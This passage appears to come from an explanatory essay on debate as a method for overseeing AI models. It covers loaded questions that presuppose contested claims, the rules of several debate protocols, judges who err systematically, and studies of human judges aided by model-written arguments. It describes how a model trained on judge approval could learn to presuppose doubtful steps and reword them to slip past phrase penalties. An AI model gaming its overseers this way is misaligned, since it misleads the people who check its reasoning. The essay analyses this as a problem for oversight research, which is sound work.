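A direct penalty on triggers would be much easier to apply, because a program can count phrases like "now that". But it would mostly reduce the wording at settled steps, where the wording does little harm. In the earlier example, the advantage was 0.315 at a contested step and only about 0.02 at a settled one. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use and β = 0.1, the wording would fall from 10% to about 5% at settled steps but still rise from 10% to about 49% at contested ones.

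A penalty above 0.315 would reverse the pressure on "now that", but the model could presuppose the contested step in other words, such as "Would a yearly inspection catch any renewed growth in time?" Growth can only be renewed if it has stopped. If the developer also penalised "renewed", the model could use another adjective or a noun phrase, or leave the step out. A penalty based on human coders' classifications would be harder to avoid, but someone would have to read the questions.

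### What an opponent adds

In court, the opposing lawyer has a reason to look for loaded questions, so the witness does not have to spot them. Debate gives this job to a second model, which earns reward when the first model's argument fails. The second model can point out that the question assumes the crack has stopped growing and that the readings are too noisy to establish this. In Lewis's account, a presupposition is accepted only if nobody objects, and in debate the second model gains by objecting.

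If the objection only makes the judge consider the open question, an exposed presupposition does no worse than neutral wording. The opponent could then reduce the advantage of presuppositional wording but never make it negative. The advantage can reverse only if exposure makes judges less likely to approve the argument than neutral wording would. Exposure might do this by making judges warier, as people were when they knew that a lawyer had written the questions. Suppose that only 40% of judges approve the step about the crack after an exposure, instead of 50%. The exposed argument would pass with probability 0.324, against 0.405 for the neutral version. Presuppositional wording would then do worse overall than neutral wording if the opponent exposed it at least 80% of the time.

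The rules of the debate determine whether the opponent can do this. In the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the first model writes out its entire argument, and the opponent decides which step, if any, the human judges.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement to write everything out. The first model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the two models repeat the process on that subclaim. The human answers only in the last round.

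Letting the prover choose is meant to stop a dishonest model from winning by splitting a false claim into so many difficult subclaims that nobody can find the wrong one. An opponent who had to point to the mistake would lose, but an estimator can lower its probabilities slightly across all the subclaims. The prover then gains little because it can't find the mistake either.

Li and colleagues give the choice back to the opponent, which can object that the argument is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims. If the objection is correct, the first model loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim. For example, suppose the first model claims that most of 99 papers support a method. If it counts 50 that do, a single mistake would overturn the claim, so the objection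 succeeds. If it counts two-thirds but most of the 99 don't support the method, at least a quarter of the papers it counted don't either, so a random check has at least that chance of finding one.

| Protocol | Who chooses the step to examine | When the human answers | What the theorem assumes about human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | The opponent | When the opponent stops the argument | Each question has a fixed probability of "yes", which counts as correct, and small changes in these probabilities have a limited effect on the result |
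| Prover-estimator debate | The first model | In the last round | Each question has one fixed answer, which counts as correct |
| Debate with a sensitivity objection | The opponent | At the end, about one subclaim | Each question has one fixed answer, which counts as correct |

All three theorems assume that the human's answer to a question is true, so the opponent gains nothing by challenging loaded wording that most judges approve. For a challenge to help, the rules would have to let the opponent ask the judge about the presupposed claim as a separate question.

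In the debates that use subclaims, the first model could also leave the crack off its list, and the debate would never reach it. Li and colleagues require that a human can easily verify that the subclaims are enough to settle the original claim. The opponent would have to show during that check that a subclaim is missing.

The two subclaim protocols also make it harder for honest models to win. They guarantee a win for an honest model only if its argument tolerates small errors in its subclaims. An argument in which every step must hold, like the one about the bridge, becomes more sensitive to such errors with each added step, so it may lose even when every step is true.

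### When judges go wrong in the same places

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of both Brown-Cohen papers, analysed what debate could do about judges who make systematic mistakes. He assumed that a judge is wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones:

Pr(the judge is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from a distribution μ

The opponent may then mark a set of questions that makes up at most ε of the distribution and replace the judge's answers to them with any others. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, the first model could win if and only if its argument would still hold despite errors on any such set. Since nobody could write out the full set of marked questions, Irving proposed using a frozen copy of the opponent to classify each question as marked or unmarked as it came up. A sample from μ would show whether the copy marked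 too many.

In the bridge debate, the opponent could mark the question that begins "Now that the crack has stopped growing" and change the judge's "yes" to "no". The model would then need other support for its conclusion, such as an independent test of the girder. But the opponent could also mark "Has the crack stopped growing?", even if judges answer it correctly. So the rule penalises any argument that depends on a single answer, however the model words the question.

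The rule also depends on which questions the fraction refers to, since trained debaters may mostly ask questions that people rarely face. Suppose engineers always misjudge loaded questions about cracks, and these make up 0.5% of the questions they normally face but 30% of those in the debates. If the opponent could overwrite 1% of the debate questions, it could correct only one in thirty of these mistakes.

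If the limit were instead 1% of the questions engineers normally meet, the opponent could correct all of these mistakes. But questions about this one bridge also make up far less than 1%, so the opponent could overwrite every answer about it and defeat any argument for waiting, however good. A comment on Irving's analysis raised the same problem, using the example of whether a particular computer program ever stops running.

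Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known right answer. Irving replied that a larger team with more expertise and time could sometimes supply better answers, which would help if the developer also knew the distribution. Alternatively, the developer could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, and then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this was not a great option, because it chooses ε to keep the system making progress, whether or not that value is safe.

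Part of Dai's problem is easier to solve for presuppositions, because judges can contradict themselves. If 80% approve the combined question, but only 50% approve the step about the crack when asked about it openly, then at least 30% approve a question that presupposes something they would not accept. The developer can detect this by comparing responses to the two wordings, even if nobody knows whether the crack has stopped.

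### Do simple aids help human judges?

The proofs do not show whether real people judge better when they get help. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people who knew that a language model was usually but not always right. In one study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question the model, whose answer was right for three of the four. Half the participants first read model-written arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate.

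People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. This was not a significant benefit overall, and the model alone was right 75% of the time. But when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate than the others. This is encouraging for debate, since an opponent is most useful when the contested step is false. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs a separate test.

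In their other study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The freelancers saw the model's answer and reasoning, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of model-written questions to look into, ranked by priority, which resembles a list of assumptions. For a translation into Lojban, for example, the list included questions about the exact meaning of each key word.

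The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. In the first of two waves of recruits, those who had the list did slightly worse. The list's content may explain this, since experts thought that only about 40% of its questions were likely to help. The freelancers could also ignore the list, unlike an engineer who had to vote on each assumption.

More worryingly, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when the answer was wrong. This happened with and without the list, and in the second wave, where each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. The researchers suggest that people took support for any part of the model's reasoning as support for its conclusion. An engineer might likewise confirm the traffic forecast and then feel surer about the crack.

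The researchers caution that their results apply only to these simple aids and offer little evidence about more elaborate methods such as full debates. Still, they suggest asking the engineer about the crack before she learns what the model concluded. This might not reduce accuracy much. Ten people who researched the same questions without seeing the model's answer were right 73% of the time, though a group that small gives only a rough estimate.
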